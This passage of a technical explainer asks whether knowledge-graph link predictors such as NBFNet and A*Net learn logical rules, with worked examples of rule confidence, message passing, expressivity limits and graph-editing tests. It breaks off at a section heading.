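# Do graph neural networks for link prediction learn logical rules? Tests by editing the graph

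## What does it mean for a link predictor to have learned a rule?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each of which links two entities by a named relation. A fact has the form relation(head entity, tail entity), so citizenOf(bernd, france) states that Bernd is a citizen of France. Entities are the nodes of the graph, and each fact is an arrow labelled with its relation. Freebase, Wikidata and Yago are large public examples that cover people, places and films; others describe genes, compounds and diseases. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, because checking every possible fact is impractical. For example, a graph may list a woman's birthplace but not her nationality.

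Link prediction, or knowledge graph completion, is the task of finding such missing facts from the facts already there. Graph neural networks are good at it, and researchers often describe one of the best known, NBFNet, as learning logical rules. That description can mean several things, and a small example graph helps to distinguish them. Its twelve facts are the nine in this table plus cityOf(lyon, france), cityOf(turin, italy) and cityOf(graz, austria).

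| Person | bornIn | citizenOf |
|---|---|---|
| anna | lyon | (nothing listed) |
| bernd | lyon | france |
| clara | turin | italy |
| david | turin | austria |
| emma | graz | austria |

Suppose that Anna is in fact French. The fact citizenOf(anna, france) is then true but missing, and a good link predictor should find it.

### Ranking candidates

To test a model, researchers hide some true facts and turn each into two queries. The hidden fact citizenOf(anna, france) gives the tail query citizenOf(anna, ?) and the head query citizenOf(?, france). The entity given in the query is called the source entity. The model scores the other entities as candidates for the blank and ranks them. Many models score the two directions separately, so a model can rank the correct answer high for one query and low for the other.

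Evaluations rank candidate facts instead of classifying each one as true or false because a knowledge graph contains no false facts to test on, and randomly generated ones are mostly nonsense, such as citizenOf(lyon, emma), which any model can reject.

Here is a possible ranking of five candidates for citizenOf(?, france), with invented scores:

| Candidate | Score | Raw rank | Filtered rank |
|---|---|---|---|
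| bernd | 3.1 | 1 | removed |
| david | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| anna | 2.2 | 3 | 2 |
| clara | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| emma | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |

Bernd is French, so the model should not be penalized for ranking him first. The usual protocol therefore filters out every known correct answer except the one under test, which moves Anna from third place to second. If the model also ranks france first for the tail query, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/2 and 1/1, or 0.75. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer is among the top k candidates, so in this example Hits@1 is 0.5 and Hits@3 is 1. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from 100th to 99th adds about 0.0001.

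Anna can reach first place in this table if her score rises or if David's falls, perhaps because the graph already lists him as a citizen of Austria. MRR is the same either way. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024), in *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs*, trace part of the success of graph neural networks to lower scores for competing candidates.

### Rules, and models that use them

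A rule is an if-then statement over relations, with variables in place of entities:

bornIn(X,A), cityOf(A,Y) → citizenOf(X,Y)

The part before the arrow is the body and the part after it is the head (unrelated to head entities or head queries). If X is anna, A is lyon and Y is france, both facts of the body are in the graph, so the rule predicts citizenOf(anna, france).

Such rules have exceptions, so each has a confidence, which is the fraction of its predictions that are already in the graph. The birthplace rule makes five predictions, one per person. Three of them are in the graph (Bernd and France, Clara and Italy, Emma and Austria), so its confidence is 3/5 = 0.6. David counts against the rule because the graph lists him as Austrian, not Italian. Anna counts against it too, although nothing in the graph contradicts her being French. A variant that Betz (2025) describes in *Symbolic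 Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* skips people with no listed citizenship, which leaves out Anna and gives 3/4.

A rule-based model first has to find its rules. The most relevant rule miner here is AnyBURL. *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2023) presents its current version. AnyBURL picks a fact, such as citizenOf(bernd, france), and takes a random walk from one of its two entities, which may go from bernd through lyon to france. It replaces entities on the path with variables, estimates the resulting rule's confidence, keeps the rule if the confidence is high enough, and repeats the process until its time is up. Some rules keep named entities, such as bornIn(X, lyon) → citizenOf(X, france), which has a confidence of 1/2 on the example graph. AnyBURL cannot write a rule that concludes that a fact does *not*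 hold.

Both of these rules predict that Anna is French, and the model must combine their confidences into one score. It can take the higher, 0.6. It can also treat the rules as independent and compute the chance that at least one is right, 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, but that is too high because both rules rely on the same fact about Anna's birthplace. Or it can learn a weight for every rule from the training facts. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, report that learned weights gave an MRR of 0.365 on the benchmark FB15k-237, compared with 0.331 for ranking by the most confident rule and breaking ties with the next. Combining confidences is a serious problem at that scale, because AnyBURL found about five million rules in a graph of 272,115 training facts.

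An embedding model instead stores a learned vector for every entity and relation, and computes scores from these vectors alone. DistMult, a simple example, multiplies three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. With the made-up vectors anna = (2, 1), citizenOf = (1, 0.5) and france = (1.5, −1), the fact citizenOf(anna, france) scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Training adjusts the vectors until true facts score higher than artificial false ones. After training, the model doesn't use the graph, so deleting bornIn(anna, lyon) leaves the score at 2.5.

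A graph neural network does read the graph when it answers. It computes a vector for each entity in rounds, a process known as message passing. In every round each entity receives one message per neighbour, and in networks for knowledge graphs the message depends on the neighbour's vector and on the relation that links the two. The network then aggregates the messages, for instance by adding them, and combines the result with the entity's previous vector:

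new vector of v = Combine(old vector of v, Aggregate(messages from the neighbours of v))

After one round of message passing, the vector of lyon can contain information about anna, and after two rounds, the vector of france can too. In R-GCN, an early network of this kind, the messages are the same for every query. NBFNet and its faster successor A\*Net start message passing from the query's source entity, so a candidate's vector describes how the source connects to it.

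### The two benchmarks

Most of the experiments use two datasets. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and has 11 relations, such as hypernym, which links a word to a broader one. Its training set contains 86,835 facts about some 40,000 entities. A perfect score is out of reach because some entities in the test set never occur in training. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports 212 such entities, which affect about 6.7% of the test facts.

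FB15k-237 comes from Freebase and covers well-known people, films and places, with 237 relations and about 14,500 entities. Toutanova and Chen introduced it in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, after a simple model had done surprisingly well on its predecessor FB15k. (The way they selected its test facts left a regularity of its own, to which a later section returns.)

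Both datasets replace older, easier ones in which many test facts were training facts reversed. A model that had seen hypernym(cat, feline) could predict hyponym(feline, cat) just by knowing that hyponym is the inverse of hypernym. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) reports this leakage as 94% for WN18 and 81% for FB15k. A model could therefore score high on the older datasets by learning little more than which relations are inverses of each other.

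In the standard test, most of the entities in the queries also appear in training. In the inductive setting, the model is tested on a new graph. *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* (2019) introduced versions of both benchmarks in which the training and test graphs share no entities. The birthplace rule applies to any graph with the same relations, but the rule about Lyon is useless unless Lyon is in the new graph, and an ordinary embedding model has no vectors for the new entities. So a model that does well on a new graph must have learned something that doesn't depend on particular entities, though the score alone doesn't show whether it is a rule.

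### Four claims

Someone who states that NBFNet has learned the birthplace rule may be making any of four claims.

In the weakest sense, a link predictor has learned a rule if its architecture can represent it, meaning that some choice of weights would make the network give a high score exactly when the rule's body holds. This can be proved without training a network. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning*, proved that networks of NBFNet's type can represent chains like the birthplace rule and that networks like R-GCN cannot, because the latter compute the vectors of anna and france independently. Such a network can detect that Anna's birthplace is a city of some country, and that France contains somebody's birthplace, but not that the two places are the same. Qiu and colleagues use the word "learn" for what they prove, but the theorem concerns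 what suitable weights could do. It applies equally to an untrained NBFNet with random weights, whose answers have nothing to do with birthplaces.

Saying that a trained model has learned a rule can mean that its predictions change as the rule implies when someone edits the graph. If cityOf(lyon, france) is deleted, the rule no longer applies to Anna, so france's score as an answer to citizenOf(anna, ?) should fall. If cityOf(graz, austria) is deleted instead, the rule gives no reason for that score to change. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues made edits of this general kind to the two benchmarks. They didn't need to retrain NBFNet and A\*Net, because both models take the graph as input when they make a prediction. Such tests provide evidence only about the particular model, on the edits and graphs tried.

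A much stronger claim is that the rule holds for the model on every possible graph. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, call a rule sound for a network if the network predicts everything the rule derives from any set of input facts. A single counterexample refutes soundness. The definition also needs a cut-off score above which a fact counts as predicted, whereas ranking facts by score does not.

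The last claim is that an identifiable part of the network carries out the rule. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks call such a part a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of components and the flow of information between them. For the birthplace rule, a researcher would look for the coordinates that carry information about Anna's birthplace to lyon and on to france, then disable them and check whether the prediction fails. Most such work has been on language models, but *MINAR* (2026) applies it to graph neural networks trained on algorithms.

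Even on the example graph, one of these claims can hold without another. One possible model gives a candidate country 1 point if the body of the birthplace rule holds, subtracts 1 point for every other country where the person is already listed as a citizen, and predicts a fact if the total is above 0.5. For Anna, france gets 1 point, so the model predicts citizenOf(anna, france). Removing cityOf(lyon, france) lowers the total to 0, and the model no longer predicts that fact. For David, italy gets 1 − 1 = 0, and deleting his birthplace lowers the total to −1. Every edit to the body of the rule moves the score in the direction the rule requires, for every person in the graph. But the rule is not sound for this model, because the rule derives citizenOf(david, italy) and the model doesn't predict it.

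That doesn't make the model worse. On these twelve facts, it avoids the one mistake that the rule makes. Something similar may be true of real networks. Morris and colleagues trained R-GCNs that often had high to near-perfect accuracy, and verified that no rule was sound for them.

The opposite case is a model that predicts every fact on every graph. All rules are sound for it, and editing the graph never changes its predictions. Some trained networks partly behave this way. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found sound rules with empty bodies in trained networks, an average of 29 of them on one dataset, and calls them "clearly absurd". A network with such a rule predicts the head unconditionally, so every other rule with the same head is also sound for it, including sensible ones.

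Two networks with different circuits could give the same answers on all graphs. One might compute the birthplace rule in a few coordinates and the other in all of them, and no edit to the graph would distinguish them. A coordinate that responds whenever the path from anna to france exists is weak evidence by itself that the network uses that path, since the final layer may give the coordinate a weight of zero.

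Anyone who relies on a prediction needs to know which claim is true. *SLogic* (2025) describes methods like NBFNet as highly effective, but generally either black boxes or models that provide path weights instead of the readable rules a rule-based model offers. A person who has a rule can check whether Anna was born in Lyon and whether Lyon is in France, and can object that in many countries citizenship follows the parents, not the place of birth. This effort is wasted if the network got its answer some other way. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a mismatch in Neural-LP and DRUM, two neural models that come with readable rules. The rules derived facts that the models did not predict and missed facts that the models did predict.

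## How does NBFNet score a link, and which rules can it represent?

For a query such as citizenOf(anna, ?), NBFNet computes a vector for every entity from the paths that connect it to Anna, and a small network turns each vector into a score. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed NBFNet in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* as a learned version of older methods that rated a pair of nodes by counting or measuring the paths between them.

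### A sum over paths

Four entities of the example graph are enough to follow the calculation. They have four facts between them: bornIn(anna, lyon), bornIn(bernd, lyon), cityOf(lyon, france) and citizenOf(bernd, france). NBFNet also adds a reversed copy of each fact under an inverse relation, such as bornIn⁻¹(lyon, anna), so that paths can run against the arrows. Two of the paths from anna to france are:

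- anna → lyon → france, along bornIn and cityOf
- anna → lyon → bernd → france, along bornIn, bornIn⁻¹ and citizenOf

The shorter path matches the body of the birthplace rule. The longer one matches a different rule, that people born in the same city are citizens of the same country.

Zhu and colleagues define the value of a pair of entities as a generalized sum over paths, in which each path contributes a generalized product of its edges:

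h(u, v) = ⊕ over all paths from u to v of [ w(e₁) ⊗ w(e₂) ⊗ … ⊗ w(eₖ) ]

Here u is the source entity, v is the candidate, and e₁ to eₖ are the edges of one path. The value w(e) of an edge depends on its relation and on the relation in the query. The operation ⊗ combines the edge values along a path, and ⊕ combines the results across paths. If ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, h is a weighted count of paths. The Katz index, a classic measure of how closely two nodes are connected, is such a count, in which each extra edge shrinks a path's contribution by a fixed factor. If ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is the minimum, h is the length of the shortest path.

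The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so methods that list them one by one have been limited to paths of about three edges.

### Two rounds by hand

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths, does without the list. Every path to france arrives through one of france's neighbours. So to cover all paths of up to t edges to france, it is enough to know the value of each neighbour for paths of up to t − 1 edges, and to extend it by one edge. With ordinary multiplication and addition, the recursion is:

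start: h₀(v) = 1 if v is the source entity, otherwise 0

round t: hₜ(v) = h₀(v) + the sum, over all edges r(x, v), of hₜ₋₁(x) × w(r)

Suppose that for citizenOf queries the weights are 2 for bornIn, 0.5 for bornIn⁻¹, 3 for cityOf, 4 for citizenOf, and 1 for the other two inverse relations. At the start, anna has the value 1 and every other node has 0. In round one, only lyon receives anything new, 1 × 2 = 2. In round two, lyon passes its value on to its three neighbours. France gets 2 × 3 = 6, bernd gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, and anna gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 on top of her starting 1. Lyon receives 1 × 2 = 2 from anna again, and nothing from bernd and france, whose values were 0 after round one.

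| Entity | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| anna | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| lyon | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bernd | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| france | 0 | 0 | 6 |

France's value of 6 is the product of the weights along the birthplace path, the only path of at most two edges from anna to france. A third round adds bernd's message, 1 × 4, and brings france to 10. Anna's value of 2 includes the path to lyon and back, because the recursion allows paths that revisit an entity.

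The shortcut is exact because multiplication distributes over addition. Adding up the values that have reached Lyon and multiplying the total by 3 gives the same result as multiplying each path's value by 3 and then adding.

If someone deletes cityOf(lyon, france) and repeats the three rounds with the same weights, the value at france is 4 instead of 10. It falls because the birthplace rule no longer applies to Anna, but it stays above zero because the path through Bernd remains.

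### What NBFNet learns

NBFNet keeps this recursion and learns the operations in it. Each entity has 32 numbers instead of one, and there are six rounds.

The source entity starts with a learned vector for the query's relation instead of a 1, and all other entities start at zero. The message along an edge is the neighbour's vector multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by a vector for the edge's relation. (Zhu and colleagues also tried adding the two vectors, and rotating one by the other.) The relation vector depends on the query, since a birthplace is better evidence of someone's citizenship than of their profession. It also differs from round to round. If it didn't, the order of relations along a path wouldn't affect the product, and a father's mother would look the same as a mother's father.

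To aggregate, the network merges an entity's incoming messages with its starting vector, applies a linear map (weighted sums of the coordinates, each with a constant added), and sets negative results to zero. This last step makes the network more flexible but breaks the exact match with a sum over paths, and Zhu and colleagues note that they have no guarantee about how much is lost. In the calculation above, all weights are positive, so an extra fact can only add paths and raise values. The learned maps can have negative weights, so an extra fact can also lower a score.

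DRUM, one of the two models with readable rules from the last section, is the special case of NBFNet without these additions. It multiplies along paths and adds across them, with several numbers per entity and weights that a recurrent network produces. Neural-LP is DRUM with a single number per entity. On FB15k-237, DRUM has an MRR of 0.343 and NBFNet 0.415. A good part of the difference comes from how NBFNet merges messages, because with a plain sum its MRR is only 0.388. NBFNet's MRR also rises with the number of rounds, from 0.345 with two to 0.409 with four and 0.415 with six, but barely improves with eight.

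After the last round, a two-layer scoring network maps each candidate's vector to a number, which a final function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. For the head query citizenOf(?, france), NBFNet rewrites the query as citizenOf⁻¹(france, ?) and starts message passing from france. This uses the same weights but a different calculation, so a fact can get different scores from its head and tail queries.

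All the weights are trained together. For each training fact, such as citizenOf(bernd, france), the procedure creates corrupted facts by replacing one of the two entities, which gives citizenOf(bernd, austria) or citizenOf(emma, france). The loss is

−log p(true fact) − the average of log(1 − p(corrupted fact))

If the network gives the true fact a probability of 0.8 and two corrupted facts 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is 0.22 + 0.23 = 0.45. The loss shrinks when the true fact's probability rises or the corrupted facts' probabilities fall. Zhu and colleagues used 32 corrupted facts for every true one. Nobody checks that the corrupted facts are false, so one of them could be citizenOf(anna, france), which is true but missing from the graph.

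The true fact is also an edge of the training graph, so the network could look it up there. Zhu and colleagues therefore hid the direct links between the two entities during training. A later section covers the side effects of this choice.

### No entity vectors

NBFNet has vectors for relations but none for entities, so adding entities to the graph doesn't add parameters. On FB15k-237 it has 3.1 million parameters, of which 3.0 million are used in the messages for the 237 relations and their inverses. TransE, a simple embedding model with a vector for every entity, has 30 million on the same dataset.

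NBFNet has no weights specific to Lyon. It therefore cannot represent AnyBURL's rule that people born in Lyon are French, unless Lyon's links happen to distinguish it from every other city. Any information NBFNet uses about Lyon comes from the facts it is given as input when it answers a query, which in the standard test are the training facts. This makes it possible to edit the graph without retraining NBFNet and to test NBFNet on new graphs.

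NBFNet scores all candidates for a query in one run of message passing. Zhu and colleagues needed 4 minutes to score the whole test set of FB15k-237. They estimated that this would take about a month with GraIL, an earlier network that extracts and processes a separate piece of the graph for every pair of entities.

A\*Net (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) saves more time by leaving out most of the graph. The idea comes from the A\* algorithm, which looks for a shortest path by exploring the most promising nodes first. In each round, the network gives every entity a priority between 0 and 1, based on the entity's current vector and the query's relation. Only the entities with the highest priorities send messages, and only along their highest-ranked edges. With 10% of the entities and 10% of the edges per round, A\*Net's results are close to those of the best methods that use the whole graph.

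The training data doesn't label which paths are important, so A\*Net learns its priorities indirectly. It multiplies every message by the sender's priority, which lets the ordinary training loss adjust the priorities, and it shares weights between the priority function and the final scoring network. This complicates tests that edit the graph, because deleting a fact can change A\*Net's score either by removing a path or by changing an entity's priority so that the search explores different parts of the graph.

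### What a candidate's vector contains about its other links

The birthplace rule concerns paths between the source and a candidate. Negative patterns often depend instead on the candidate's other links. In the query citizenOf(?, france), for example, it matters that David is already listed as a citizen of Austria and that Anna has no listed citizenship.

The inverse edges bring this information to the candidate. Because the graph contains citizenOf(david, austria), it also contains an edge from austria to david labelled citizenOf⁻¹, and david receives a message along it. In round one that message is zero, since only the source, france, starts with a non-zero vector. But the linear map adds a constant to each coordinate, so after round one other entities can have non-zero vectors, even if no path from the source has reached them. From round two on, austria's message can leave a trace of citizenOf⁻¹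 in david's vector. Anna's vector has no such trace because she has no such edge. The scoring network can then give this trace a negative weight.

Because France has its own starting vector, the model can also distinguish a link to France from a link to any other country. If a candidate has a direct link to the source, it receives the source's message over that link in round one, and its vector can record the link's relation.

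A candidate's vector can also reflect how many links the candidate has. The best version of NBFNet merges messages with principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA), which takes their mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation, then adds copies of all four scaled up and down by the number of messages. Zhu and colleagues mention only that PNA learns "the types and scales" of the aggregation, but their parameter count fits this usual form of PNA. It implies that the linear map takes in 13 vectors per entity, which would be PNA's twelve summaries and the entity's previous vector. Since every fact has a reversed copy, the number of messages is the number of facts that mention the entity. NBFNet could therefore favour well-connected candidates without following any rule.

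### A logic for the rules that fit

Qiu and colleagues proved that networks of NBFNet's type can represent the birthplace rule and that R-GCN cannot. This is because NBFNet gives the source a special starting vector and R-GCN does not. Once this vector marks anna, lyon's vector can encode after one round that the marked person was born there. The two facts join at lyon, so france's vector can encode after two rounds that it contains the marked person's birthplace.

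Qiu and colleagues describe exactly which rules fit. The body of the rule has to be a statement about the candidate in graded modal logic, a small logic that can count neighbours. Its statements about an entity x start from two kinds of basic statement: that x is the source entity, and that x has some property that its starting vector records. If A and B are statements, then so are:

- not A(x)
- A(x) and B(x)
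- at least N entities y have the relation r to x and satisfy A(y)

The birthplace rule takes three steps in this logic:

A₁(x): x is the source entity

A₂(x): at least one y has bornIn(y, x) and satisfies A₁(y)

A₃(x): at least one y has cityOf(y, x) and satisfies A₂(y)

For the query citizenOf(anna, ?), A₁ is true of anna, A₂ of lyon and A₃ of france.

To prove that a network can represent all such statements, Qiu and colleagues construct one by hand. It gives each entity one coordinate per statement, which is 1 if the statement is true of the entity and 0 if it is false. If a and b are the coordinates for A and B, the network computes "not A" as 1 − a and "A and B" as a + b − 1. For "at least N", it adds up a over all neighbours with the right relation, subtracts N and adds 1. After each step, it replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. For N = 2, three such neighbours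 with a = 1 give 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which becomes 1, while a single one gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

Because this logic includes "not", it covers both ordinary rules and the negative patterns that Betz and colleagues looked for. For the query citizenOf(?, france), a network of this type can represent the statement that a candidate was born in a French city and is not listed as a citizen of any country other than France. AnyBURL's rules cannot express the second condition.

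The theorem is about one rule at a time, and it leaves open how many rules fit into a network of a given size.

### A rule that does not fit

Some rule bodies connect their variables in ways this logic cannot express. An invented example is the rule that a person is a citizen of a country if they work for a company that has both an office in one of that country's cities and an owner who is a citizen of that country.

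worksFor(X,C), officeIn(C,A), cityOf(A,Y), ownedBy(C,O), citizenOf(O,Y) → citizenOf(X,Y)

Suppose that Anna works for two companies, Alpha and Beta, each with one office and one owner, and compare two graphs:

| | Alpha's office | Alpha's owner | Beta's office | Beta's owner | Does the rule make Anna French? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | in France | French | in Italy | Italian | yes |
| Graph 2 | in France | Italian | in Italy | French | no |

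In both graphs, France has one city where one of Anna's employers has an office, and one citizen who owns one of her employers. The messages that reach france are the same whether or not these are the same employer. The other entities also receive the same messages in both graphs, because each company has one office and one owner, and each office city and each owner is linked to one company and one country. Every round therefore produces the same vectors in both graphs, so NBFNet gives citizenOf(anna, france) the same score.

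Qiu and colleagues call this shape U. Without the condition that both chains pass through the same company, the rule has the shape they call T, which NBFNet can represent.

In 2023, Huang, Romero and colleagues analysed the same class of networks with the relational Weisfeiler-Leman test (recounted in *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The test gives every entity a colour and updates it each round, based on the entity's old colour, its neighbours' colours and the relations that connect them. If two entities have the same colour after six rounds, any six-round network of this kind gives them the same vector, whatever its weights. Huang and colleagues proved that networks that mark the source can represent strictly more than networks like R-GCN. But in the company example, france has the same colour in both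 graphs even if anna starts with a colour of her own.

### Tests on artificial graphs

Qiu and colleagues tested the theory on six artificial graphs, each built around one rule shape. They generated examples of the shape and added random facts so that a simpler rule wouldn't be enough. They also added the conclusions that followed when the random facts happened to complete the rule's conditions. Then they trained networks to predict the rule's head and measured accuracy as Hits@1.

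| Body of the rule | Test facts | R-GCN | NBFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three facts | 254 | 1.6% | 100% |
| Chain of four facts | 424 | 3.1% | 100% |
| Chain, and an entity on it has a further link | 57 | 4.4% | 100% |
| Chain, and an entity on it has two further links | 126 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two chains (T) | 15 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Two chains through the same entity (U) | 183 | 1.4% | 54.1% |

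The pattern matches the theory, although shape T has only 15 test facts. NBFNet's 54.1% on shape U doesn't contradict the theorem, because a network that applies the looser rule T instead will be right whenever no wrong candidate also satisfies T.

These graphs are much easier than real ones, because a single rule determines every answer and its body is always complete. When Qiu and colleagues deleted random edges, NBFNet-type networks got worse quickly. On the chain of three facts, accuracy fell to 89.9% with 5% of the edges gone, 83.7% with 10% and 52.3% with 20%. Most of that loss is probably unavoidable. If a fifth of the edges is missing, the chance that a given chain of three is still complete is only 0.8³, or about 51%. Real knowledge graphs are missing many facts too, so even when a network has learned a rule perfectly, part of the rule's body will often be absent from the graph.

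One way to handle shape U is to give each entity with many outgoing links its own starting vector, as Qiu and colleagues did. If Alpha and Beta have different starting vectors, france's vector can encode that both chains came through Alpha. This raised NBFNet's accuracy on shape U to 83.8%. But the starting vectors belong to particular entities, so what a network learns about them is of little use on a new graph.

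Yu and colleagues' network, PN-GNN, doesn't use labels. It first runs NBFNet's message passing. For each candidate, it then collects the final vectors of the entities on paths between the source and the candidate, groups them by the entities' distance from each end, and combines them with the candidate's own vector. In the company example, the group one step from anna and two steps from france contains only Alpha in graph 1, but both Alpha and Beta in graph 2. If PN-GNN adds up the vectors in each group, the totals differ, so the scores can differ too. Yu and colleagues proved that PN-GNN can represent shape U as well as everything NBFNet can, and that each further step of distance lets it represent new rules.

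These extensions improve results only slightly on the standard benchmarks. PN-GNN raised MRR from 0.415 to 0.423 on FB15k-237 and from 0.551 to 0.555 on WN18RR. Either rules of shape U are rare in these datasets, or other regularities lead to the same answers.

PN-GNN can provably represent the rule for shape U. In the artificial graph for that shape, every answer follows from the rule and the training set consists of examples of it, yet the trained network was right only 69.9% of the time. Some choice of weights would have done better, but training didn't find it.

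### Path information without training

An experiment with an untrained network separates the effect of NBFNet's architecture from what training adds. In *Relatron*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) make predictions from relational databases by treating them as graphs with table rows as nodes. They ran an NBFNet once with random weights and fitted only a linear formula on its output vectors.

One task was to predict which users of a question-and-answer site would earn a badge in the next three months. The untrained network with its fitted formula scored a random user who earned a badge above a random user who didn't more than 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a single task, and it isn't link prediction on a knowledge graph. Part of the result may come from how many links a user has rather than from longer paths.

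The hand calculation shows how random weights can be useful. Suppose we draw random weights of 0.7 for bornIn and −1.3 for cityOf. After two rounds, france's value is 0.7 × (−1.3) = −0.91 if the birthplace path exists and 0 if it doesn't. A path with other relations would usually give a different number. Chen and colleagues compare such a network to a hash function, which assigns arbitrary but consistent codes to its inputs. With many coordinates, each with its own random weights, a linear formula has a good chance of identifying the kinds of path that matter.

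This limits what researchers can conclude from looking inside NBFNet. Even if they can tell from france's vector whether Anna was born in a French city, this is no evidence that NBFNet learned a rule, because the same may be true before training.

Deleting cityOf(lyon, france) changes france's value even in the untrained network. With these random weights, the value rises from −0.91 to 0, although it should fall because the deletion removes a reason to think that Anna is French. With other random weights, it would have fallen. A change in score after an edit therefore shows only that information about the path reaches the output. Evidence that training has found the birthplace rule has to come from the direction of the change, across many people and countries.

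## How can editing the graph show that a model uses a rule?

Zhu and colleagues explain NBFNet's predictions without editing the graph. They list the source-to-candidate paths to which each prediction is most sensitive. These paths often look like instances of rules, but they are weak evidence that the model has learned a rule.

### Ranking paths by gradient

Suppose that every edge has a strength, which is 1 if the edge is in the graph and 0 if it is missing. The gradient of an edge is the rate at which the predicted probability changes when the edge's strength moves slightly away from 1. Zhu and colleagues would like to compute such a rate for every path, but there are too many paths. Instead, they add up the gradients of the edges on a path:

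importance of a path ≈ gradient(e₁) + gradient(e₂) + … + gradient(eₖ)

The gradients are computed by automatic differentiation, which is also used to adjust the weights in training. A beam search then looks for the paths with the highest totals, extending only the most promising partial paths at each step.

In one example from Zhu and colleagues, using FB15k-237, the model predicts that O. Hardy has US nationality. The most important path (0.243) goes through R. Little, an American who impersonated Hardy. The next (0.224) goes through the ethnic group of Scottish Americans, who live in the US. They interpret such paths as "soft logical entailment", such as the rule that if someone's impersonator is American, that person is too.

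The sum over edges can mislead. In the hand calculation from the last section, france's value of 10 consisted of 6 from the birthplace path and 4 from the path through Bernd. The edge from anna to lyon has a gradient of 10, because both paths use it. The edge from lyon to france has a gradient of 6, and the two remaining edges on Bernd's path have 4 each. The totals are 10 + 6 = 16 for the birthplace path and 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 for the path through Bernd, so the path that contributes less comes first. (Dividing by the number of edges would restore the order here, with 8 against 6.)

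A gradient also describes the effect of a slight change in a fact's strength, while deleting the fact reduces its strength to 0. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, prove that the two agree in networks without non-linear steps, as long as each round has its own copy of every edge. NBFNet sets negative results to zero, which is a non-linear step. Suppose one coordinate is max(0, 1 − 2s), where s is the strength of some edge. With the edge in place, the coordinate is 0 and stays 0 if s changes slightly, so the gradient is 0. But deleting the edge raises the coordinate to 1. A network could implement a negative pattern this way, and the gradient would not detect it.

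How much this matters depends on the task. He and colleagues lowered edge strengths step by step from 1 to 0 in three common types of graph neural network. Few gradients changed sign when the networks classified nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a 2026 comparison of eight methods on eight datasets, found that only a few methods had gradients that consistently picked out edges that were more predictive than randomly chosen ones.

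Even an exact importance score would apply to only one prediction. The path through R. Little contains particular people, whereas a rule implies that the same relations have the same effect for anyone. *RulE* (2022), which presents a link predictor with explicit rules, therefore describes NBFNet as interpretable at the level of paths but not rules. Some path also always ranks highest, even if the network is untrained.

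### The test, step by step

An edit test starts from the rule instead of the prediction. Testing the birthplace rule this way requires adding four facts to the example graph: visited(anna, paris), cityOf(paris, france), cityOf(nice, france) and hasConsulateOf(lyon, italy).

1. State the rule and the direction of its effect. If the model uses bornIn(X,A), cityOf(A,Y) → citizenOf(X,Y), a fact should score higher when the body holds.
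2. Pick a fact to score. The rule derives citizenOf(anna, france), which is not in the graph.
3. Find a fact that switches the rule on or off for it. Deleting cityOf(lyon, france) switches the rule off, because Anna has no other birthplace.
4. Score citizenOf(anna, france) before and after the deletion, with the same weights.
5. Restore the graph, make a control edit and score the fact again. Deleting cityOf(paris, france) also costs France a city and breaks a two-edge path from Anna, but the rule doesn't use this path, because Anna only visited Paris.
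6. Subtract the change under the control edit from the change under the test edit.
7. Repeat this for many facts, and check whether the rankings move as well as the scores.

The results for citizenOf(anna, ?) might look like this, with invented scores:

| Graph | france | italy | austria | Rank of france |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Without cityOf(lyon, france) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 |
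| Without cityOf(paris, france) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

France's score falls by 2.3 under the test edit and by 0.4 under the control edit, so the net effect is −1.9. France also drops from first to third place under the test edit but stays first under the control edit. If the test edit had lowered all three countries' scores by 2.3, the model would still have ranked France first, so the change in score would have had no practical effect.

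Before repeating the test on Clara, the tester has to remove her Italian citizenship from the graph, because otherwise a model could read the answer off directly. David is a useful case even though he isn't Italian, because the rule derives citizenOf(david, italy), and a model that uses the rule should give it a lower score once cityOf(turin, italy) is gone. Suppose the net effects for Anna, Clara, Emma and David are −1.9, −1.4, −2.2 and +0.3. The mean is −1.3, but it hides that David's net effect has the wrong sign, so the share of cases with the predicted sign is worth reporting too.

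The test can also run in reverse. If the graph contains someone with no listed birthplace, adding the fact that they were born in Lyon should raise France's score. For a negative pattern, the expected changes are reversed, so completing the pattern should lower the score.

Betz and colleagues switched patterns both on and off in the two benchmarks, and restored the original graph after every edit. Betz explains that a real benchmark contains so many patterns and connections that it is hard to isolate the effect of one rule without an edit. On a small artificial graph, a model's answers alone can show what it has learned.

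### Four explanations and four edits

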